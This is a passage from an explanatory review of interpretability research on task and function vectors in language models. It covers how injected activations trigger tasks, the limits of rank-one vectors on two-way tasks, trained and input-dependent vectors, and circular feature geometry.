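All twelve averages were above the predicted range, some only slightly, which suggests that the whole test was easier than Nadaf had expected. One reason may be that Nadaf took the best result across every layer and several strengths. Another is that the templates name the task. "The plural of mouse is" already specifies a plural, so the vector may only need to make the model answer at once and in the right form. Todd and colleagues' plain zero-shot prompts gave GPT-J only the word, so the vector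 had to supply much more. Nadaf used each vector only on its own task, but adding, say, the past-tense vector to a prompt for a plural would help separate the vector's effect on the task from its effect on the answer format. If the model then gave more correct plurals, the vector would be supplying the format.

The result for first letters is also less secure, because Nadaf counted an answer as correct if the expected text appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens. This rule is very lenient for single letters, since a model that merely repeated "table" would be marked correct for producing a "t".

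### Does a vector select a skill or supply one?

Each model tended to do well with a vector on the same tasks it did well on with no vector and no examples. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.72 to 0.87, where 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly. Nadaf concludes that vectors redirect abilities a model already has rather than teach it new ones.

Zero-shot accuracy is a poor measure of what a model can do. Llama-3.1-8B named the right capital for only 8% of the countries without examples, but for 84% with five examples, so it had the facts but didn't produce them from the bare template. Accuracy with five examples better predicts how well a vector will work. Its correlation with the vector's accuracy, calculated from the accuracies in Nadaf's paper, is 0.82 to 0.94 across the six models, and in every model it is higher than the correlation for zero-shot accuracy.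 Each correlation is based on 12 tasks, so the exact values matter less than the consistent ordering.

| Task and model | No examples | Five examples | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital, Llama base | 8% | 84% | 66.5% |
| Country to capital, Mistral base | 14% | 18% | 24.0% |
| Hypernym, Llama base | 4% | 9% | 8.5% |
| Hypernym, Gemma base | 21% | 92% | 90.2% |
| Upper case, Gemma base | 6% | 100% | 71.8% |
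| Upper case, Mistral base | 1% | 8% | 3.0% |
| Reversing a word, Llama instruct | 5% | 47% | 18.5% |
| Colour of an object, Gemma base | 9% | 12% | 52.2% |
| First letter, Gemma instruct | 41% | 15% | 74.8% |

With the vector, accuracy on hypernyms ranged from 8.5% in the base version of Llama to 90.2% in the base version of Gemma. With five examples instead, the two models scored 9% and 92%, so the vector did about as well as examples in both. Llama could hardly do the task as posed, so its low score is not evidence that hypernyms lack a direction.

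Reversing a word in the instruct version of Llama is a more informative failure, because the model scored 47% with examples but 18.5% with the vector. It had some skill that the vector could not trigger. A vector seems to work well only if the model can do the task with examples, but that isn't always enough.

The last two rows of the table appear to contradict this, because the vector far outperformed the examples. It is more likely that the examples understated what the model could do than that the vector brought out an ability they could not. The instruct version of Gemma named first letters less accurately with five examples than with none, so the examples must have made it perform worse. The vector also had the advantage of the best layer and strength, and of the lenient scoring for letters.

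As with antonyms, the vector is the same for every input, so the link between each country and its capital has to come from the model's weights. It is unclear whether the vector selects the whole procedure or only part of it, such as the kind of answer to give. Average accuracy cannot settle this, but it would help to know whether the model gets the same words right with the vector as it does with the examples.

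Further training on instructions made the vectors more effective. Their average accuracy was higher in the instruct version of each model than in the base version, by 21 points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. In Llama, the vector's accuracy on the capital cities task rose from 66.5% to 92.0%, while accuracy with five examples rose only from 84% to 86%. Training can therefore make a skill easier to trigger with a vector without changing the skill itself much.

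### Moving a vector to another template

A vector extracted from "The plural of {X} is" might work only for that wording. Nadaf therefore tested each vector on the other seven templates for its task, which gave 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 over all tasks and models. Among tasks with at least 10% accuracy on their own templates, the average drop in accuracy was between 1.9 and 5.8 percentage points, depending on the model. In the base version of Llama, accuracy went from 73.8% to 74.4% on antonyms, from 89.2% to 79.3% on past tenses and from 83.3% to 65.6% on Spanish translation. It made no measurable difference whether the two templates had the same style (two questions, for example) or different styles (a question and computer-like notation, for example).

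Vectors that failed on new templates were usually weak on their own template too (the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93). Some templates yield poor vectors. In the base version of Llama, the vector from "{X} in uppercase is" never worked on its own template, while the one from "The uppercase version of {X} is" worked 90% of the time. The plural vectors ranged from 16% to 100%. The 41.3% average for upper case therefore includes at least one very good vector, and a researcher who tried only one template could have concluded that the task has a direction or that it has none, depending on the template.

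On the plural task, the same model was slightly more accurate with vectors from other templates (88.7%) than with each template's own vector (84.5%). At least one template must have done better with another template's vector, so a plural vector can work on a zero-shot prompt even when few-shot prompts in the same template fail to produce a good one.

This is good evidence that the vectors do not depend on one exact sentence, but weaker evidence that they encode the task in the abstract, because every template contains a word such as "plural" or "antonym". A vector that mostly meant "answer immediately with one word" would also transfer well. Results are less favourable on a harder test, in which prompts pose the same task in more distant formats.

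### Three thousand everyday tasks

Nadaf's tasks all have short answers. Tikhonov and colleagues tested a far wider range, starting from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with sample answers that an OpenAI model had written. They used a language model to select instructions that allow at least 30 different inputs and have checkable answers, such as "Rewrite the given sentence to incorporate a hyperbole". Language models then wrote at least 30 input–output pairs for each instruction, which produced 3,096 tasks.

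In each trial, the group gave Llama-3-8B seven pairs from a task. They then used Hendel and colleagues' method to move the activation at the last arrow into a prompt with only a new input. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so a language model graded each output from 0 to 10 for correctness and separately for format.

The vectors worked best at layer 15, but even there the average grade for correctness was below 3. Grades for instructions beginning with "convert", "classify" or "analyze" were clearly higher at that layer, while grades for those beginning with "edit" or "describe" were about the same at every layer. Format grades were higher than correctness grades throughout, so the vectors often led to the right kind of answer with the wrong content. Part of this gap is due to the grading rules, because even a wrong category label earned a high format grade.

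The averages include both near-complete successes and complete failures, as these outputs show:

| Task and input | No vector | Vector | Seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose technology, business, travel or sports: "World Cup football results" | "A list of the" | "Sports" | "Sports" |
| Turn into an order: "It's crucial to save water." | "Saving water is crucial." | "Save water." | "Save water." |
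| Sort by type: "Banana, Pen, Shark" | "Banana, Shark, Pen" | The same three words in several orders | "Banana: Fruit, Pen: Writing Instrument, Shark: Animal" |
| Label the parts of speech: "We love to travel in the summer." | The sentence repeated | The sentence repeated | A label after every word |

The vector also worked well for translating a sentence about a novel into French. The output matched the few-shot translation except that it began "Ce livre" ("this book") instead of "Le roman" ("the novel"). Without the vector, the model paraphrased the sentence in English.

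In the successful cases, the start of the answer determines much of the rest. Once the model has begun a sentence in French, it is likely to continue in French. Sorting and labelling require the model to alternate between copying a word and adding something to it, and a vector that acts only at the start may not keep this pattern going. A handful of outputs can't establish this explanation, but it fits what researchers found when they looked inside longer answers.

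### Answers with several parts

Tikhonov and colleagues considered two reasons why a vector might fail on a task that the model can do with examples. The vector might contain all the necessary information along with a lot of noise, or some of the information might be elsewhere. To find out, they built a task with three clearly separate parts. The input is an advertisement for a car, and the output gives its colour, city and model in JSON, a format that stores data as named fields:

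{"color":"red","city":"Sydney","model":"Cullinan"}

The JSON fields always come in the same order. The group gave Llama-3-8B seven examples and recorded the layer 15 activation at each token of the last one. They then had the model write the JSON for a new car without any examples, and at each step replaced its current activation with one from the last example. When they used the activation from just before the colour in the example, the model wrote the new car's colour. The example car had a different colour, so that activation can't have contained the answer. It seems to have triggered something like "now give the colour", and the model found the colour in the new advertisement.

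They repeated the experiment on 100 pairs of prompts and measured the average probability of the correct next token. They inserted the usual single vector at the arrow, before the JSON began, and the part vectors at the matching tokens inside the JSON.

| Next token | No vector | Single vector at the arrow | Part vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
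| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector changed almost nothing. The city and the model were fairly likely even without a vector, probably because the earlier part of the JSON had already shown what kind of answer should come next.

This comparison changes two things. The part vectors differ from one another, and each acts immediately before the token it is meant to produce. The single vector acts once, at the arrow, and can influence later tokens only if the model attends to that position. It might therefore have failed because of timing, not missing information. Injecting the same arrow vector again before every field would control for this. The experiment also used only one layer of one model, so the missing information could have been available at another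 layer.

The field names are weaker evidence than the values. They were the same in every example, so an activation taken from just before "color" may only encode that word as the next output, and moving it to the new prompt would make the model produce the word there. This can't explain the rise for the colours themselves, from 0.02 to 0.61, because the right colour differed from car to car. The values therefore support the view that each part of the task has its own vector. Finding a car's colour in a text is also a precise task, so the result is better evidence that this composite task has several vectors than that precise tasks have no vector.

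*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* comes closer to providing the missing control. The researchers tested Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion, using prompts that put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. They injected the activation from each letter and punctuation mark of this format separately, at the same place in a zero-shot prompt. In Gemma 3, mainly the activation from the colon just before the answer restored the task. Activations from the other format tokens gave accuracy close to zero for most tasks.

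The task was still recognisable at those other tokens. In the largest Gemma model, a classifier trained only on activations from those tokens also identified the task from the activation at the colon, with no errors on tasks that have a single answer. The same identifying signal is therefore present at the colon, where the model also adds something that lets the activation trigger the task. The phrase "just in time" means that a usable task vector appears when the model is about to need it.

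To find out how long a vector's effect lasts, the group tested tasks whose answers have several parts. Some repeated one task, such as giving the antonym of each word in "fall, everybody, intact". Others operated on a whole list, for example by reversing it. A third kind combined different tasks, so that the input "Gambia, heavy, Game & Watch" required a capital, an antonym and a company, giving "Banjul, light, Nintendo". One vector from the colon supported the whole answer for some of the repeated tasks and list operations, but only the first part for the combined tasks.

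The researchers then tried to restore the later parts by injecting vectors at the commas between answers. When they reused the vector from the colon, the next answer was right in less than 0.5% of cases in all six models. When they used the activation from the matching comma in a few-shot prompt, it was right in 20–46% of cases, depending on the model. Changing when the original vector was injected was therefore not enough, which makes it less likely that timing alone explains the car experiment, although the models and tasks were different. Each comma vector also worked only for the answer right after it, and accuracy on later answers was below 2%.

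Even the right comma vectors did worse than vectors for the same tasks on their own. The researchers suspect that the full representation of a later part is spread over the colon and the comma. The colon vector for antonyms also differs somewhat depending on whether antonyms are the whole task or the first part of a combination, although both versions lead to the same first answer. Some of this difference may come from the vocabulary of the other parts.

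### Short answers that still resist

Counting is another obstacle, besides length. In the just-in-time study, vectors for 12 of the 14 tasks with a single answer worked better when the prompt contained more examples. The two exceptions involved counting, such as how many of the words "snake, gold, indigo" are colours. The Gemma models became much better at counting as the number of examples rose to 32, but their vectors recovered less than half of that accuracy at every model size. Giving a colour's position in a list of three words was not an exception, so numeric answers alone don't explain the problem.

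The researchers suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not condense into a single activation. Alternatively, the activation may contain what is needed, but injecting it may not restart the process. Replacing an activation could also erase results from earlier layers. Adding function vectors preserves those results, but it did not solve the problem in Qwen3. The researchers could not get function vectors to work on Gemma 3, perhaps because its activations are so large that the added vector has little influence.

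Which tasks are difficult also depends on the model. In Qwen3, the counting tasks were hard again, but so were translating English into French and picking the first of five words. Picking the first item had been one of the easiest tasks in Hendel and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tested vectors for tasks on whole sentences in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B. One task was to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". Another was to find the scope of the negation, the part of the sentence it affects. The model had to give the scope in several formats, such as copying it out, bracketing it or giving only its last word. As in Todd and colleagues' main results, the researchers scored the vectors only on sentences that the model had answered correctly when given ten examples.

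At the best layers, vectors for finding the negating word reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. These figures are similar to those for antonyms, but the task has very few possible answers. Always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of the full test set, slightly more than either model got right with ten examples (62.0% and 64.3%). A vector that only made "not" more likely could therefore have reached much of this accuracy, just as a vector for the coarse task "name a month" would sometimes produce the right month.

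For scope, the vectors scored between 0% and 50%, depending on the model, the format and the kind of vector. Copying a whole activation usually worked better than adding a function vector. The researchers suggest two possible reasons for the low scores: the answers contain several tokens, or the models don't learn the concept of scope from examples. The first can't fully explain the scores, because the vectors for giving only the last word of the scope also had little effect in GPT-J. The second is hard to assess from sentences that the models had already answered correctly, since in many of them the scope is everything from the negating word to the end. A rule that always copied this part would be right for 55.7% of the full test set, and GPT-J scored 56.9% with ten examples. GPT-J may therefore have been doing a simpler task than the researchers intended, which the vectors still often failed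 to trigger.

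## Can one fixed vector carry any task?

Many failed injections may have practical causes, such as a poor template, the wrong layer or bad timing. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yuxin Dong and colleagues argue that even with these problems fixed, no single vector would work for some tasks that a model can do. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single example in the prompt, blended from all the examples the model read during extraction. In a simplified transformer, one blended example cannot convey a task that runs both ways, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b".

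### A vector that acts like one example

Dong and colleagues analyse transformers with linear attention. An ordinary attention head converts its scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Linear attention skips this conversion, which makes the network simple enough to analyse mathematically.

The network has to infer a matrix W from examples, and W changes from prompt to prompt. Each example has an input x, which is a list of numbers, and an output y = Wx of the same length. The prompt presents each example as an input, an arrow and an output, and every arrow starts as a list of zeros.

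The group proves that training could settle on weights with a particular structure, and the weights of networks that they trained closely matched it. A network with this structure handles a prompt in three steps:

1. The first layer joins each input to its output, so that one activation holds a whole example.
2. The same layer fills the arrows with weighted sums of the examples. If the columns of X are the inputs, the columns of Y are the outputs and β is a list of weights, the last arrow now holds a blended input Xβ and a blended output Yβ.
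3. The next layer estimates W from the examples and applies the estimate to the query.

Leaving out a scaling factor, the estimate is

W' = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ = YXᵀ

Each term yxᵀ is a matrix that turns a query z into (x·z)y. The more closely the query matches an example's input, the more of that example's output goes into the answer. One step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, gives the same estimate if it starts from a matrix of zeros.

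Now suppose a researcher copies the last arrow's activation into a prompt that contains only a new query. The later layers have a single example to work with, the blend (Xβ, Yβ), so their estimate becomes

W' = Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ

A case with two examples shows what the blend loses. Let the task be to swap (1, 0) and (0, 1). With both examples in the prompt, the estimate is

(0, 1)ᵀ(1, 0) + (1, 0)ᵀ(0, 1)

which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0), as it should. If we blend the examples in equal parts, the blended input and the blended output are both (½, ½). The estimate then turns either query into (¼, ¼), which is no closer to one answer than to the other. The blend no longer shows which input goes with which output. Different weights would not help, because every answer would still be a multiple of Yβ.

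Some of the group's experiments support the comparison with a single example. In small linear-attention networks, an injected vector did about as well as a prompt with one real example. But they tested only tasks whose outputs all lie on one line, so the test could not show the vector failing on harder ones. In a pretrained language model, they found that the final arrow in the prompt drew on all the example outputs at layer 12, just before the best layer for injection. When they changed one example at a time, later examples affected the vector more, as their theory predicts.

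The conjecture could also explain why the plural vector in GPT-J decodes to plural nouns, since half of a blended example is outputs. The conjecture fits less well with the antonym vector, which decodes mostly to words that are not answers.

In Llama-13B, the vector often worked much better than one real example. On grammar tasks, the model scored 85.2% with the vector and no examples in the prompt, compared with 56.2% with one example and no vector. The scores were 73.5% and 57.8% on translation, and nearly equal on factual knowledge, at 68.8% and 69.5%. These results are compatible with the conjecture, because a blend of ten examples may represent a task better than any one of them. They would also make sense if the vector only identified the task and did not act like an example.

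### Why a rank-one map cannot swap two words

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. The matrix that swaps (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank two because its outputs fill a plane. Every output of Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ is a multiple of Yβ, so that matrix has rank one.

Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can swap two vectors x and y only if y = x or y = −x. The proof takes a few lines:

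1. Any rank-one matrix has the form W = abᵀ, so Wz = (b·z)a for every z. All its outputs are multiples of a.
2. Suppose that Wx = y and Wy = x, and that neither vector is zero. Then x and y are both multiples of a, so y = cx for some number c.
3. It follows that x = Wy = W(cx) = cWx = cy = c²x.
4. Therefore c² = 1, and c is either 1 or −1.

Both cases are possible. The matrix xxᵀ/‖x‖² leaves x as it is, and the negative of that matrix turns x into −x.

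As in the earlier proof about fixed steps between word vectors, the difficulty is that doing the task twice must restore the original word.

### Two-way tasks in Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in a real language model by combining ordinary tasks with their inverses. For letter case, they used prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". Each input still has one correct answer, but the right conversion depends on whether the letter is a capital. The researchers used Hendel and colleagues' method to extract vectors from prompts with ten examples.

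| Task (Llama-7B) | Forward, vector | Reverse, vector | Two-way, ten examples | Two-way, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| English and Italian | 78% | 74% | 70% | 47% |
| English and Spanish | 88% | 75% | 64% | 43% |
| "go" and "going" | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| "go" and "went" | 91% | 96% | 52% | 33% |
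| "go" and "gone" | 82% | 65% | 55% | 33% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonym | – | – | 83% | 73% |

Letter case gives the clearest result. Llama-7B swapped the case of letters perfectly when given examples. A vector could make it convert lowercase to uppercase, or uppercase to lowercase, but when one vector had to do both, accuracy fell to 55%. The model usually produced the right letter, but whether it was uppercase or lowercase was unpredictable.

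Other rows are weaker evidence, because the model also struggled when it had examples. It turned "go" into "went" 98% of the time and "went" into "go" 99% of the time, but its accuracy was only 52% when one prompt included both conversions. A vector from that prompt was unlikely to do well. The low score for French is weak evidence for the same reason. The rows for Italian, "going" and plurals are more informative, since the model got at least 70% right with examples and the vector still scored 23 to 39 percentage points lower.

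Most of the two-way scores are close to what a vector would get if it triggered the task in only one direction. If half the queries are English and half are Spanish, a vector that always made the model translate into Spanish would score about 44%, and the actual score was 43%. For "going", the same calculation gives about 48%, and the vector scored 41%. For plurals, it gives 39% or 45%, depending on the direction, and the vector scored 51%.

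This suggests an explanation unrelated to rank. The extraction prompt ends with a dummy query, and the copied activation comes from the arrow after it. If the dummy query is "d", that activation may encode "now give the capital" instead of "swap the case". Similarly, in the car advertisement experiment, the activation from just before the colour triggered only the colour part of the answer. One could test this explanation by comparing vectors extracted with a small letter as the dummy query and vectors extracted with a capital. If each kind triggered only its own conversion, small to capital or capital to small, the model would be representing case swapping as two operations and selecting one before it reached the arrow.

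### Adding more vectors

If one vector acts like one example, several vectors should act like several examples and overcome the limit. Dong and colleagues tested this on prompts containing one to four real examples, so each prompt had two to five arrows. They compared replacing the activation at just the last arrow with replacing the activations at every arrow. Each replacement used a vector from a different ten-example prompt.

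| Examples in the prompt (Llama-13B, two-way tasks) | No vector | Vector at last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 50.7% | – |
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors added 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points on two-way tasks. In Pythia-12B they added less than one point. A single real example helped Llama-13B far more, raising the one-vector method's accuracy from 50.7% to 60.4%. A language model reads from left to right, so only the last arrow can draw on the whole prompt. The group says this may be why vectors at earlier arrows have little influence.

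These results don't show whether several vectors could convey a two-way task on their own. A prompt without examples has only one arrow, so every test of several vectors also included real examples. The theory predicts gains, but the observed gains are too small to show that the number of vectors is the main obstacle.

### Does the limit apply to a real language model?

The proof is sound, but it applies to a simplified network. The rank-one formula implies that a vector should fail even on the one-way task of changing small letters to capitals, because that task requires 26 different outputs and all outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line. Llama-7B scored 91% on this task, so some part of the real model must combine the vector with the query in a way that the simplified network cannot.

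Dong and colleagues link the two exceptions in the table to special cases, copying to y = x and antonyms to y = −x. But the proof covers only one pair of words at a time. A rank-one matrix that copies "A" can't also copy "B" unless their vectors lie on the same line, so the formula doesn't explain how a vector for copying reached 98%. For antonyms, "happy" and "sad" would need exactly opposite vectors, and the vectors for every other pair of adjectives would have to lie on that same line. A simpler explanation is that one instruction covers every query in each task, "repeat the input" for copying and "give the opposite" for antonyms. In the translation tasks, the model must first work out which of two instructions applies.

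Todd and colleagues' "next item" vector, which took GPT-J from "December" back to "January", is another counterexample. A rank-one matrix cannot cycle through the twelve months, for much the same reason that it cannot swap two words. Each month's vector would have to be the same multiple c of the one before. After twelve steps c¹² would have to equal 1, so c could only be 1 or −1, and there would be at most two distinct vectors for the twelve months.

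The limit also depends on how the simplified network stores information. It keeps inputs and outputs in separate halves of each activation, and the half for the query's output starts empty, so the network must build the entire answer from the estimated matrix. Suppose instead that one activation stored both a letter's identity and its case, as two numbers, with −1 for small and +1 for capital. Then "a" might be (5, −1) and "A" would be (5, +1). To swap case, the network can leave the first number alone and subtract twice the second number from itself. The matrix for this change has rank one, although the complete operation, including keeping the letter, has rank two. Real transformers carry information forward in the residual stream, so a low-rank change could be enough for a two-way task.

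A fixed vector need not contain the map from inputs to outputs. When a vector v is added to an activation x, the model computes F(x + v), where F is all the later layers. In a purely linear network this equals F(x) + F(v), so v can only add the same amount to every output. In a nonlinear network, v can switch F from one procedure to another, and the selected procedure can have any rank.

A very small network is enough to show this. Let the activation be (x₁, x₂, s), where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and s is normally 0. Write [u] for u when u is positive and for 0 otherwise, which is a common nonlinear step in neural networks. The outputs are

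out₁ = [x₁ − s] + [x₂ − (1 − s)]

out₂ = [x₂ − s] + [x₁ − (1 − s)]

With s = 0, the network returns (x₁, x₂). Adding the fixed vector v = (0, 0, 1) changes s to 1, and the network returns (x₂, x₁). With v added, the network therefore maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0), the two-way task that no rank-one matrix can do. The vector only triggers the swap and contains no information about how to perform it.

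In principle, then, a fixed vector can trigger a two-way task if the later layers already contain the procedure and a switch for it. Whether a language model has such a switch depends on its training. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a term that can be added to the training objective of small transformers to encourage task vectors to form. The low score for case swapping in Llama-7B is good evidence that this way of extracting vectors fails on that task, but some other direction in the model might still work.

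### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Another way to look for a task direction is to search for it directly. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, add an adjustable vector to the last token's activation and use gradient descent to make the correct answers more likely. The loss for a query x with the correct answer y is

−log P(y | x, v)

Only v changes, and the model's weights stay fixed. This approach does not assume that the best vector appears somewhere in the model's activations when it processes examples.

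They trained vectors for seven tasks in Llama3.1-8B. Three came from Todd and colleagues' collection: capital cities, antonyms, and giving the first letter of a word as a capital. The other four were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. With injection at layer 16 of 32, the average accuracies were:

| Vector | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues' method | 37.80% |
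| Function vector | 37.30% |
| Trained vector | 83.49% |

Prompts with eight examples gave slightly less than 80%. The trained vectors also did better than the extracted vectors at every other layer, which matters because layer 16 may not be the best layer for extracted vectors. The trained vectors even worked to some extent in late layers, where extracted vectors fail.

The trained vectors had far more data. For antonyms, the group used 240 word pairs for training and another 160 to decide when to stop, while each extraction prompt contained eight examples. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of which method is better. It still shows whether a better vector exists, because the group measured accuracy on queries not used in training.

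Adding more vectors helped only a little here too. Training five different vectors, one at each of the last five tokens, raised average accuracy from 83.49% to 86.43%. One vector at every fourth layer gave 82.44%, and combining the two approaches reduced accuracy to 51.39%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the three word tasks. For these seven tasks, one well-chosen vector seems to achieve most of what several can. On film reviews, one vector at the first layer also did slightly better than LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that makes small changes to the model's weights. The vector reached 92.89% with half as many trainable parameters as LoRA, which reached 91.63%.

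Training can, however, find a vector that the model never produces itself. A trained vector that works therefore shows that its direction can trigger the task, but not that the model uses this direction when it learns from examples. Yang and colleagues trained five vectors for each task and found that those for the same task pointed in similar directions. The similarity was strong in the Llama 2 models and moderate in Llama3.1-8B, so training does not pick an arbitrary direction, though it may not always find the same one.

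A vector may also need to do very little to reach high accuracy on classification. The group fitted a matrix that predicts how an injected vector changes the final activation on film reviews. They used it to build a vector meant to raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative", and at most layers this vector worked about as well as the trained one. Favouring both labels does not determine which one the model chooses, so the model must have worked out the sentiment from the review, and the vector only had to make it answer with one of the two labels.

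A transfer test supports the same conclusion. A vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 46.21% on a similar task with the same two labels, which is no better than guessing, and at most 1.3% on the five other tasks. The vector carried over the set of possible answers but apparently not the judgement. The 83.49% average therefore doesn't show that a single vector can trigger rules of any complexity.

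Training a vector would be the natural way to test the rank-one argument, but no published experiment seems to have done this for case swapping or any of the other combined tasks in Llama-7B. Antonyms are the only one of the seven tasks that runs both ways, and extracted vectors could already do antonyms fairly well. If a trained vector swapped letter case reliably, it would show that a suitable direction exists and that the low scores came from extraction. A failure would be harder to interpret, because gradient descent can miss a good solution. Testing several layers and starting points would help, as would checking that the same procedure succeeds on each one-way task.

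### Letting the added vector depend on the input

If one fixed vector is not enough, a researcher can add a different vector for each query. A matrix is the simplest way to compute it. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used this idea for relations between things, such as a country and its capital. They approximated the step from the activation s of the first item to the representation o of the second as

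o ≈ Ws + b

where W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. The word-vector step from "king" to "queen" is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged and b does all the work. With a general matrix, the change can differ from one input to the next, so the formula also covers two-way tasks such as the case swap with two numbers. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model's own response to small changes in s. The approximation worked for many relations but not for all, even among those that the model knew well.

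Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared fixed and input-dependent changes within one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. They took the final activation for each query twice, once with 30 examples in the prompt and once with none, and tried to predict the difference from the zero-shot activation h alone. They used three kinds of prediction:

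- a constant c, which is the average difference over the training queries
- a linear map Wh
- a network with two layers, W₂[W₁h], where the brackets again set negative numbers to zero

They then added the predicted difference to h. The table shows the average accuracy on eight classification benchmarks for this method, the unaided model, and vectors extracted with Hendel and colleagues' method.

| Method (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | Average accuracy |
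|---|---|
| No examples and no vector | 63.48% |
| Constant at the final layer | 55.72% |
| Hendel and colleagues' method | 70.75% |
| Linear map at the final layer | 75.21% |
| Two-layer network at the final layer | 77.74% |
| 30 examples in the prompt | 82.66% |

The linear map beat the constant by almost 20 percentage points, and the two-layer network added another 2.5. Kwon and colleagues also measured how far the predicted label probabilities were from those the model gives with examples, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The constant scored 0.694, the linear map 0.147 and the two-layer network 0.132. Letting the change depend linearly on the input therefore gave most of the improvement over a constant change.

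This looks like strong evidence against fixed vectors, but the constant was at a serious disadvantage. The group added it after the last layer, immediately before the model scores its vocabulary. If γ(y) is the stored vector for the label y, its new score is

γ(y) · (h + c) = γ(y) · h + γ(y) · c

The last term is the same for every query, so it can make the model favour "positive" over "negative" in general, but it can't make this preference depend on the review. No later layers remain to combine c with the input, so the experiment does not test F(x + v) with a nonlinear F.

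For the same reason, adding a constant at this point could not make a model swap letter case if the model would otherwise repeat its input. Suppose that after "a" the model scores "a" two points above "A", and that after "A" it scores "A" two points above "a". The constant would have to raise "A" by more than two points relative to "a" to swap the first input, but lower it by more than two points to swap the second. A vector added earlier can avoid this conflict because later layers can respond to it differently for each query, as they did with the antonym vector in GPT-J.

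The extracted vectors in the table are also fixed, and they scored 15 points higher than the constant. They enter the model before the final layer, which may explain much of the gap, although the two methods also obtain the vector differently. The fairest test would compare the linear map with a fixed vector trained for an early or middle layer, on the same benchmarks. The closest available figures are for film reviews in the same model, where Yang and colleagues report 92.89% for a trained vector at the first layer and Kwon and colleagues report 90.08% for the linear map. The prompts and training data differed, so the small lead means little, but on this task a fixed vector at least matched a change that depended on the input.

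The linear map is also much larger than a task vector, with nearly 17 million numbers in LLaMA-3.1-8B compared with 4,096. Kwon and colleagues fitted it to the model's own activations without using the correct labels for the training queries, so it summarises how examples change the model's behaviour. It still produces a different vector for each query. Its success is evidence that examples have a roughly linear effect at the final layer of this model, which is a weaker claim than that the task has its own direction.

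## How many dimensions does a task representation take?

Kwon and colleagues' linear map added a different vector for each query. If those vectors had differed only in length, the task would still have had a single direction. When the vectors also differ in direction, we can estimate how many independent directions they span. Estimates for calendar arithmetic, adding a constant and factual relations range from 1 to 92. A count means little unless we know what varied among the activations used to compute it.

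### Lines, planes and curves

A feature is one-dimensional if the model records its value as a single number along a single direction, as with the male-to-female direction in LLaMA-2. A city's position needs two numbers, latitude and longitude. If a model stores them along two directions, the feature is two-dimensional, but it is still linear because a linear formula can recover each number.

A feature can also lie on a curve. Suppose we place the days of the week at equal steps around a circle, with Monday as day 0, so that day k has the coordinates

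(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first number, so telling them apart takes both. A different line could give every day its own value, but no line can place each day equally close to the day before and the day after.

"Dimension" has two meanings here. The circle of months takes up two dimensions of activation space, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) uses the second meaning and classes the circle as one-dimensional. It sorts earlier discoveries into flat ones, such as maps of US states, and one-dimensional ones, and claims to have found the first that is neither. Counting directions means using the first meaning, in which the circle has two dimensions and more complicated curves have more. Kantamneni and Tegmark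 (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found numbers arranged on a helix in GPT-J. Removing the helix's dimensions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole layer.

### Days of the week on a circle

Anyone could bundle two unrelated features together and call them one two-dimensional feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore proposed a definition that rules this out. A feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

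- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)
- a and b are never active at the same time

Latitude and longitude might meet the first condition, and dog breeds might meet the second, with one direction per breed. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. On a circle, x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y, and rotating the circle doesn't change this.

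Real activations are noisy, so the group replaced the two conditions with scores. The first is the smallest amount of information the two coordinates share across all rotations. The second is the largest fraction of points that fit in a thin band around any one line. A circle should score high on the first and low on the second.

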